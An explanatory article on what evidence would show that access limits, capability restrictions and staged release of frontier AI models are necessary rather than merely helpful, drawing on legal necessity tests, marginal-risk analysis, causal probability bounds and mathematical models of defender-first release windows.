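# Evidence That Access Limits and Staged Release Are Necessary for Frontier AI Models

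## What makes a release restriction necessary rather than helpful

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, whose abilities match or approach the best yet built. There is no agreed threshold for the frontier. Lawmakers have used training computation as a rough marker, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, because the boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

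Developers and governments now withhold some frontier models from the public, temporarily or permanently, mainly because they worry about misuse. A model that can find flaws in a company's software can help the company fix them, but it can also help a criminal break in. Anthropic, for instance, held its Mythos model back from public release over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Restricting access also has drawbacks. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) list harms of excessive caution that include useful applications never being built, delayed safety research, and more concentrated power over AI.

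A restriction is helpful if expected harm is lower with it than with no restriction. This is easy to show, because nearly any restriction lowers the risk of misuse at least a little by limiting who can use the model, but it doesn't justify much. A restriction is necessary only if it keeps harm within a stated limit and no feasible, less restrictive measure would. This is a far stronger claim and needs different evidence.

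### From internal use to open weights

There are many steps between fully closed and fully open release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, which the table below condenses. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which other software can send requests to a model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model itself.

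| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Access through an app | Type requests into the developer's product | Monitor, filter, update, cut off users |
| Access through an API | Build the model into their own software | The same |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a version for their own purposes on the developer's servers | The same, though fine-tuning can wear away safeguards |
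| Open weights | Download, run, alter and share the model | Nothing, for copies already out |
| Open weights, code and data | Also study and repeat the training | Nothing, for copies already out |

The biggest step is to open weights, because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights are released. In the three rows above it, the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it only through the provider's servers, so the provider can still correct a mistake. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take down an open-weight model, which Bengio and colleagues point out deters many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it and pass it on.

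A restriction can apply to access, capability or timing. An access limit is a rule on who may use a model or in what form. Kembery and colleagues classify these limits by the part of the model a developer shares (outputs, weights, training data), what a user may do with it (query, inspect, modify), and which group may do it. For example, an outside auditor might inspect the weights of a model that the public can use only through a chat window. A capability restriction leaves the model available but removes, blocks or reroutes some of what it can do. A developer might remove hazardous biology from the training data, or have a second model intercept requests for working cyberattacks.

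In a staged release, a developer controls the timing of access by opening a model to successively wider groups. If the early group is made up of people who protect others, such as security teams, the period before public release is a defender-first window. In an older sense, "staged release" means releasing successively larger versions of a model. Solaiman recounts that OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four versions over nine months.

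Real releases combine these channels. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Z.AI, conclude from this case that it is often more useful to ask which release channel fits than whether to release at all. Each additional channel may be a milder alternative that would have worked, so the more channels there are, the harder it is to sustain the claim that a given restriction is necessary.

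### A formal definition

Let H(r) stand for the expected harm under a measure r, that is, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up over some stated period. Let h* stand for the amount of harm that the decision-maker will tolerate. The measure r is necessary if both of these hold:

- H(r) ≤ h*
- H(r′) > h* for every feasible measure r′ that is less restrictive than r

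Suppose that expected harm, in arbitrary units, is 10 if a developer releases a model openly, 3 if the developer releases it with safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks), and 2 if the developer delays release by 90 days. Suppose also that the delay burdens legitimate users more than the safeguards do, and that these three options are the only feasible ones.

| Tolerated harm h* | Mildest measure that meets it | Status of the 90-day delay |
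|---|---|---|
| 12 | Open release | Helpful, unnecessary |
| 4 | Safeguards | Helpful, unnecessary |
| 2.5 | The delay | Necessary |
| 1 | None of the three | Helpful, but too weak |

In every row, the delay cuts expected harm by 8 compared with open release and by 1 compared with safeguards. The verdict changes only because the tolerance changes. In the bottom row, the delay fails because it reduces harm too little, not because it does more than the situation requires.

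Under the definition, only "feasible" alternatives count, including combinations of existing measures. A perfect misuse filter would make almost every access limit unnecessary, but it doesn't count because nobody has built one. If existing safeguards together with a 30-day delay would reduce harm to 2.4, the 90-day delay is no longer necessary at a tolerance of 2.5, even though every number in the original example was right. Calling a restriction necessary is therefore a claim about all the feasible milder options, and a single good counterexample refutes it.

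The other is "less restrictive". Is a 90-day delay for everyone milder than a permanent identity check? The delay ends, while the check goes on for ever and shuts out people without the right papers, but most users would barely notice it. No measurement ranks those two without some view on whose access matters. Toh and Jain, whose proposal comes closest to the definition above, get round the difficulty by putting breadth of access on a single scale X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The permissible breadth is then the largest X at which expected risk stays within a tolerance R_max:

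B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}

Here C is the system's capability, A its autonomy, D the stakes of the domain in which people use it, and K the strength of the controls that remain at that access level. A restriction below B is tighter than the risk requires. The formula obscures the ranking problem by including it in X. It also assumes that broader access always means weaker control, so it barely accounts for defenders who would use their access to reduce harm.

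### Where the tolerance comes from

Tests and trials can improve an estimate of H(r), but no experiment can measure h*, because how much expected harm a society should accept in exchange for a useful technology is a judgement about values.

Other dangerous industries have put that judgement in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers also use the ALARP rule, under which an operator must bring a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That rule can require a restriction that is merely helpful. With a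 tolerance of 4, the delay in the worked example is unnecessary, but an ALARP regulator might well require it for the extra unit of safety if it imposed almost no burden.

Frontier AI has almost nothing comparable. Developers mostly use model ability as a stand-in for risk, relying on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra protection. Ziosi and colleagues object that this captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors that determine its likelihood, such as who the attackers are. Reviewers found little in companies' published policies that set an actual risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance because its policy used the terms "severe harm" and "acceptable" levels of risk without defining either.

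*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) in principle assigns regulators to set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, developers set one implicitly whenever they choose their protections, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it is. If a restriction reduces harm further than every milder measure would, it counts as necessary when the tolerance h* equals the harm that remains under it. A developer who never states a tolerance can therefore call any such restriction necessary and never be wrong. Two people can also agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about whether the delay is necessary, because one tolerates 4 and the other 2.5.

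### How courts test necessity

Courts have had to separate the necessary from the merely useful for decades, in cases that had nothing to do with AI.

In EU law, necessity is the middle step of a proportionality test. Judges ask whether a measure suits its aim, then whether a less onerous measure would achieve that aim equally well, and then whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. In the classic example, *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), German law kept a French blackcurrant liqueur off the market because it contained too little alcohol. The German government argued, among other things, that the rule protected consumers from being misled. The Court of Justice replied that a label showing the alcohol content would also protect them. The Court applied a softer version of the test in *Fedesa* (1990), which concerned a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. It left lawmakers wide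 discretion and would have struck down the ban only if it had been manifestly inappropriate.

American courts apply a "least restrictive means" test when a law burdens certain fundamental rights, such as by restricting speech because of its content. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) is especially relevant here because it concerned a restriction on timing. Congress had required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only when children were unlikely to be watching, and most operators chose the late hours. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because another provision already let any household ask its operator to block a channel, and the government had not shown that this milder, targeted measure would fail. Laws that regulate speech without regard to content face a lower standard. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about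 concert volume in Central Park, the Court held that such a rule need not be the least restrictive one available.

World Trade Organization (WTO) law lets a country restrict trade where this is "necessary" to protect human life or health. In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the WTO's Appellate Body read "necessary" as much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution". A measure fails this test if a less trade-restrictive alternative was reasonably available. An alternative doesn't qualify if it exists only in theory or would be prohibitively expensive for the country, and it must also deliver the level of protection the country has chosen. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld France's asbestos ban against a challenge from Canada, which had proposed "controlled use" instead. It accepted that France could aim to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease altogether, which controlled use could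 not do.

All three systems look for a milder measure that would work, but they differ in how they treat the tolerance, h* in the definition above. WTO members largely choose their own, and France in effect chose zero. EU judges can review the tolerance indirectly in their last step, since a measure that is strictly necessary for an extreme aim may still impose too great a burden. The formal definition has no such step, so a restriction can satisfy it and still be a bad idea. The systems also differ on the burden of proof. The US government had to show that blocking on request would not work, whereas in a WTO dispute the complaining country must first name the alternative.

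These tests constrain governments but not a company that decides to hold back its own model. A developer's claim that a restriction is necessary may therefore never be reviewed by anyone with the power to reject it.

### Four claims in one

A statement such as "we had to delay this model by 90 days" bundles together four claims:

1. Releasing the model would cause harm beyond the tolerated level.
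2. The restriction would bring that harm down to the tolerated level.
3. No weaker measure would do so.
4. The restriction covers no more people or functions, and lasts no longer, than it has to.

Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for the others. Suppose a developer delays a model's release by 90 days because a careful trial found that novices with the model are much better at breaking into computer networks than novices without it. Even if the trial is sound, it supports only the claim that release would cause harm. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the novices will use that one, and the delay will achieve little. If account checks on a hosted version would catch the same people, a weaker measure would have been enough. And if the danger lies in software flaws that the affected companies can repair in 30 days, the last 60 days of the delay protect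 nobody.

The claim about scope and duration is a special case of the one before it, since a shorter delay is a weaker measure. It is listed separately because its evidence goes out of date. The case for a restriction may no longer hold three months later, once defenders have patched their systems or a rival has released a similar model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, proposes a release memorandum that names the decision horizon, lists the classes of people affected, estimates each class's chance of getting the capability with and without the restriction, and defines what would reopen the decision. If a restriction has neither a review date nor a stated trigger for lifting it, there is little basis for judging whether it has lasted too long.

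### Marginal risk

Whether releasing a model would cause harm depends on what would happen under a different release decision. The relevant quantity is usually called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* because much of the debate over open weights had skipped the comparison. For example, if a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on Wikipedia, the model's answer alone does not show added risk.

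Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete. They also applied it to two cases. They judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since people were already using open image models to make them. Their judgement on software flaws concerns the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about present ones. They also assumed in that case that defenders would keep better access to the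 best tools than attackers have.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness. Developers still use different baselines, however. Ziosi and colleagues found them comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's, and each choice gives a different answer. The most informative comparison for judging whether a restriction is necessary is with the next milder or next stricter form of release. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this when they suggest measuring open release against release through an API. In the worked example, open release adds 7 units of harm compared with a release with safeguards.

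Marginal risk is a difference between two situations, while h* is a limit on a total, so a series of releases can exceed h* even though each looks minor compared with the one before. If the tolerated total is 4, the present level is 2, and each new model adds 0.5, the fifth release takes the total to 4.5. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, and Ziosi and colleagues compare it to the boiling frog. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh added risk against the benefits of release or the opportunity cost of holding back, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They do not offer it as a complete basis for release decisions. A marginal risk near zero is strong evidence that restricting that one model is unnecessary, but a high marginal risk does not settle whether the restriction is necessary, because something milder might have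 been enough.

### The probability of necessity

Causal theory has a precise quantity with a confusingly similar name. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, defined the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the event did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

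PN = P(Y_x′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

where Y_x′ is the value that Y would have taken had X been false. The idea comes up in lawsuits. A patient took a drug and died; how likely is it that the patient would have lived without it?

For a release restriction, let X be "the developer restricted the model" and Y be "no serious harm followed". PN is then the share of safe, restricted launches that were safe only because of the restriction. Nobody can observe it directly, since no launch happens both ways. But Tian and Pearl show that frequencies can pin it between two bounds, provided that X is exogenous, which roughly means that the restricted and unrestricted cases are as comparable as if someone had assigned them by lottery. Writing x and y for "X is true" and "Y is true", and x′ and y′ for their opposites, the bounds are

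max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

Suppose that 98% of launches with a restriction end safely, compared with 90% of launches without one. The lower bound is (0.98 − 0.90) / 0.98, or 8.2%. The upper bound is 0.10 / 0.98, or 10.2%.

Out of 1,000 launches, 980 would be safe with the restriction and 900 without it, so the restriction must prevent harm in at least 80. It can't prevent harm in more than 100, because only 100 would go wrong without it. It would reach 100 only if it also caused harm in 20 launches that would otherwise have been safe, perhaps by keeping a tool from defenders who needed it. If the restriction never causes harm in this way, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PN is 80/980, or about 8.2%. With or without that assumption, about nine in ten of the safe launches would have been safe without the restriction, so on these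 numbers a developer who cites a safe launch as proof that the restriction was needed is usually wrong.

It would be just as wrong to conclude from a low PN that the restriction was unnecessary as a policy. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5%, and failure rates are 2% with the restriction and 10% with open release. The restriction is necessary if the best milder measure has a failure rate of 6%, but not if account checks would reduce the rate to 4%. PN is between 8 and 10% in both situations because the formula includes neither the tolerance nor any alternative except having no restriction. Conversely, if 90% of open releases went wrong, PN would be around 90%, but the restriction would still be unnecessary if account checks kept failures to 4%. Replacing open release with account checks in the formula gives a PN of 2 to 4% with these numbers, but the tolerance would still be missing.

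Exogeneity is also a poor assumption for real release decisions. Developers restrict the models that worry them most, so the record of unrestricted models probably makes release look safer than it would have been for the restricted ones. The simple calculation then understates PN. Tian and Pearl use invented data on a drug to show how large such an error can be. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who don't, which suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among its users. Records of patients who chose for themselves show 2 deaths per 1,000 among users and 28 among non-users. Combining the two sources gives a PN of 100%. The terminally ill had avoided the drug, so every user who died would have lived without it. The trial was sound, but it measured the drug's average effect across all patients rather than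 its effect on those who chose to take it.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives bounds for cases where chance affects the outcome, so that the same launch under the same conditions could have different results. The assumption that background conditions stay constant is harder to avoid. Tian and Pearl note that policy-makers can use the bounds only while it holds, which is reasonable for a patient's genes but much less so for an economy. Release decisions are like the economy in this respect. A rival's model may come out on day 40 of a 90-day delay, and after that the developer is withholding something that people can get elsewhere.

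## Mathematical models of who a delay slows down

A delay holds people back only until they can get the same capability elsewhere. In the example where the rival's model comes out on day 40, people who can use that model wait 40 days, while everyone else waits the full 90. If most of the first group are attackers and most of the second are defenders, the delay may do more harm than good.

Daniel Commey built a mathematical model around this possibility in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The model ranks release policies by their benefits minus their harms and has no equivalent of the tolerance h*, so it can't show by itself that a restriction is necessary. But it identifies what would have to be true for a restriction to do better than a milder measure.

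### The actors and the options

There are three groups of people in the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue a substitute when a developer restricts an AI model. Opportunistic adversaries don't, and misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate software maintainers and organisations that protect systems, often on small budgets. The developer chooses among four policies:

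- **Controlled access:** the AI model stays hosted or gated indefinitely.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get it at once, and after a time τ anyone can download it with safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** anyone can download it at once, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** anyone can download it at once, with almost nothing to stop misuse.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute for the model after a random time T_S, and defenders find one after a random time T_D. Commey assumes that these times are exponentially distributed with rates λ_S and λ_D, so an actor's chance of finding a substitute in the next month does not depend on how long the actor has already waited. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, since another model may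 be good enough for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion.

The rate at which an actor obtains a substitute is the sum of the rates for each separate route. These routes include theft, leaks, a rival's release, and distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one. Suppose theft alone would take four years on average, a rate of 0.25 per year, and all the other routes together have a rate of 1.75. The total rate is then 2 per year, so the average wait is six months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that wait by less than a month.

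Commey scores each policy r by its welfare:

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b is the flow of benefits to users, H is the expected harm at time t, and I is a one-time loss, such as the expected damage from being unable to recall weights. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years. One part of the harm comes from opportunistic misuse, and the other grows with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do. Commey's values for all of these, including the discount rate of 0.35 a year, are illustrative and do not come from data.

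### Who gets the capability first

An actor who finds a substitute at time T has the capability from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaging over the possible values of T gives the actor's expected time with the capability under controlled access:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage over defenders exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the developer released the weights immediately, so under restriction adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95.

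A policymaker may care more about a fixed date, such as one year from now. The chance that an actor still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to that actor, immediate release adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to what the actor can do then. When the capability is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. The table shows the result after one year in three situations, with q = 1 for each group except adversaries in the last row.

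| Situation | λ_S | λ_D | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries slightly faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries much faster, but the capability is worth 5 to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, yet release still adds more for adversaries than for defenders, so λ_S > λ_D isn't enough to justify release. The table leaves out opportunistic adversaries, who rarely have a substitute. Release gives them nearly the full value of the capability, however fast the other two groups find substitutes.

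### When open release beats controlled access

To compare whole policies, Commey uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in a straight line with adversaries' capability. Let D be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries do once they have the capability. Under open release they do it from the start, for a discounted total of D/ρ. Under controlled access they start only when they find a substitute, which reduces the total by D/(λ_S + ρ). Let N stand for everything else that changes with release: benefits to users and stronger defence, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. Then

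W(release) − W(control) = N − D/(λ_S + ρ)

The second term is the harm that control prevents by delaying sophisticated adversaries. It shrinks as they get faster, as the table shows for D = 1.

| Adversaries' average wait | λ_S | Harm that control prevents |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 0 | 2.86 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.74 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.23 |

Release is better than control when λ_S exceeds D/N − ρ. If N is 0.5, that threshold is 1.65 a year, so control is better only if adversaries need more than about seven months on average.

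For some values of N, there is no threshold. If N is zero or negative, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses equal or outweigh the benefits of release, control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries are. If N is above 2.86, release is better even if control would keep the capability from them permanently. The common argument that "the serious attackers will get it anyway" therefore can't settle the matter, because it establishes only that the second term is small. Anyone arguing for release still has to show that N is positive.

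Controlled access also has no effect on a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Commey concludes that in that case it is justified only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents elsewhere outweigh what defenders lose.

N depends heavily on what extra defenders contribute. Commey argues for broad access on the grounds that a thousand maintainers cover programs, languages and jurisdictions that more copies of one company's workflow would miss. If they do, N rises and the threshold falls. But if most of the new users never deploy protection, broad access adds very little to defence.

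Safeguards on open weights also affect N. Commey assumes they have no effect on sophisticated adversaries, who can remove them. They can still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunists to outweigh the defensive work they obstruct. With Commey's illustrative values, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' output by 13%. A developer must therefore rule out safeguarded open weights before calling controlled access necessary.

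### How often a head start works

A defender-first window protects people only if defenders finish deploying their fixes before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish. At time t, the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S t), and the density of defenders finishing at that moment is μe^(−μt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

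P(success) = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The second accounts for the end of the window. If adversaries need six months on average (λ_S = 2), the chances are:

| Defenders' average deployment time | 30-day window | 90-day window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 26% | 51% | 67% |
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 7% | 17% | 33% |

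A 30-day window for fast defenders works more often than a 90-day window for slow ones. Once a window is long compared with the adversaries' average wait, extending it barely raises the chance of success. In Commey's example, where μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4, a one-year window and an unlimited window both have an 11% chance of success, to the nearest percentage point.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, provides some empirical evidence about μ. It analysed 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reported flaws to software vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from a report to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days. Google's Chrome browser was faster, at 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outside. If these times were exponentially distributed, μ would be 2.1 to 2.6 for the Zero Day Initiative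 advisories and 5.6 to 7.0 for Chrome. With λ_S still at 2, a 90-day window would then succeed 33 to 39% of the time for the typical vendor and 62 to 69% for Chrome.

Even those figures are probably too optimistic about deployment, because they cover only the time between someone reporting a flaw and the vendor releasing a patch. They leave out the time defenders need to find the flaw and users need to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. But the formula also counts the window as a failure as soon as adversaries have a substitute, although they would still need time to find a flaw and build an attack.

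The constant-chance assumption also affects the results. Suppose adversaries are waiting for a rival's open-weight model that is certain to come out in exactly six months. The average wait is the same as before, but no adversary can get access earlier, so a 90-day window with μ = 4 succeeds 63% of the time instead of 51%. A rival's release would also reach attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey's model treats their waiting times as independent. Commey suggests modeling theft, leaks and foreign releases as separate routes, since the timing of each probably follows its own pattern.

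### A model in which attackers never catch up early

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption about substitutes in *The Oracle's Gambit* and get a result much more favourable to delay. In their game, an AI lab first chooses how long to give defenders exclusive access. Defenders and an adversary then race over each software flaw in one-week rounds. Defenders must detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The adversary only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch.

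The shorter path gives the adversary an advantage when both sides have the same AI model. A panel of five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated how often each step would succeed in a given week. By their estimates, an adversary using Anthropic's Mythos Preview would need about seven weeks on average to develop an exploit for a single flaw, while defenders using the same model would need about ten to ship a patch. An adversary with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need nearly twelve. Landolt and colleagues find that the protection comes from defenders having a better model than the adversary. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos together, attacks become more frequent and defenders are barely better off.

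In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, giving defenders early access was the best option in 80 to 95% of draws, depending on which new AI model the lab was releasing. With two flaws, the best early-access period for Mythos was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowered attack frequency to 0.27 from 0.34 under immediate public release. The best length depends on the penalty for delay, which they chose from a range because no public data could determine it.

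More importantly, the adversary in the game stays a generation behind for the whole window and can't steal a model or use a rival's. If λ_S is 2, the chance that an adversary still has no substitute after 168 days is only 40%. The game therefore gives a good explanation of why a head start would help, but it assumes that the adversary has no substitute during the window, which is the deciding factor in Commey's formula. The lab in the game can also choose only public release, a window or a full embargo. Because release with safeguards is not an option, a result that favors the window can't show that safeguards would have been too weak.

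### What software disclosure can teach

Economists had already studied a similar delay in the disclosure of software flaws. Publishing a flaw immediately helps attackers, but keeping it secret forever leaves the vendor with little reason to fix it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body that sets a protected period before disclosure and a vendor that responds by choosing when to release a patch. The best policy in the model is a deadline between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy. Ninety days, sometimes with an extension, later became the industry norm.

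In their model, the length of the delay changes how fast the vendor works. Commey's formula keeps μ fixed, so a longer window always looks at least slightly better. Suppose that doubling a window from 90 to 180 days makes defenders work half as fast, so that μ falls from 4 to 2. With λ_S at 2, the chance of success falls from 51% to 43%, whereas without the slowdown it would have risen to 63%. A developer who extends a window to give defenders more time therefore needs some evidence that they will use it.

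Disclosure deadlines also rely on flaws being hard enough to find that nobody else finds the same one before the vendor fixes it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. AI may make rediscovery much more common, because different AI models tend to find the same bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs found by AI coding agents with those that maintainers had fixed. In that study, another model found 87% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna had caught in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those that Luna had missed every time. This overlap raises the risk that an attacker with a substitute model will find a flaw before the vendor fixes it. It also means that defenders who start early are probably fixing the flaws that attackers would find first.

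The dispute over whether lessons from software apply to AI at all goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics used arguments from the same field. One of two students who replicated the model pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

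Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against this borrowing. They listed the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. For attackers, these are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but not discover it themselves. For defenders, it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

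Software vendors can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. In a case closer to AI, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication is more likely to help attackers in AI than in computer security.

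Under the window formula, a defence that takes five years to develop and distribute has a μ of 0.2, and if λ_S is 2, no window of any length succeeds more than 9% of the time. A defender-first window therefore makes sense for software flaws but much less sense for pathogens or impersonation, where a developer would have to justify a restriction on other grounds.

Shevlane and Dafoe also disagree with Commey about what should count as a substitute. They argue that researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Commey includes rivals' releases in λ_S. This difference can change whether a restriction looks worthwhile. If ten labs could each release a similar model, each can correctly conclude that its own restraint would achieve little, and all ten may then release. A regulator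 who can bind all ten should leave their releases out of λ_S, since the rule would prevent them. A single company can't control its rivals, so it would overestimate the effect of its own delay if it left their releases out.

### What the simulation found

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model, in which large gaps between adversaries and defenders do disproportionate harm. With the illustrative values, the defender-first window ranked slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, and controlled access came third. The best window was 1.72 years, but this figure isn't a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey set.

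Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights came first at 43.6% of these points and the defender-first window at 31.3%. Controlled access won only 18.3% of them, and open weights with minimal restrictions won 6.8%. Narrower and wider ranges gave quite different shares:

| Winning policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
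|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| One of the other two | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

In the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights were only just ahead of controlled access, at 33.4%.

The 18% in the reference result is the share of chosen points at which controlled access is the best policy, not the probability that it is best. The share depends on which values are tried. Suppose a simpler model had one input, and controlled access was best whenever that input was below 1. An analyst who tried values from 0 to 4 would find controlled access best 25% of the time, and one who tried values from 0 to 2 would find it best 50% of the time, even if they agreed completely about the world. A probability would require evidence about how likely each value is. Commey has no such evidence and presents the shares only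 as a description of the chosen points.

The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was the better option at 25.3% of points in the quarter of the range where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect, with control's share rising from 2.5% where misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. The benefits of wider access also mattered more than substitution speed, with control's share falling from 31.5% to 6.5% as those benefits grew. The results therefore depend at least as much on how many unsophisticated people would misuse an open model, and how much everyone else would gain from it, as on whether sophisticated adversaries can get round a restriction, which was the simulation's starting question.

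### Six quantities that nobody has measured

A model of this kind can establish which facts decide the matter, but it can't supply them. Commey lists six that remain unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders need to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to get from access to tested, deployed protection, and how much this varies.
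4. How many attackers only easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra defensive work broader participation produces, and how costly it is to turn the capability into protection rather than attack.
6. How often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

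Researchers have measured quantities close to some of these. Evaluators have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but the gap between release dates can differ from λ_S, because an agency that steals the weights may have the capability sooner and a group without enough computing power may have it later. For deployment, Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured how many flaws companies disclosed and how quickly they fixed them after Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos, but could not observe whether users installed the patches.

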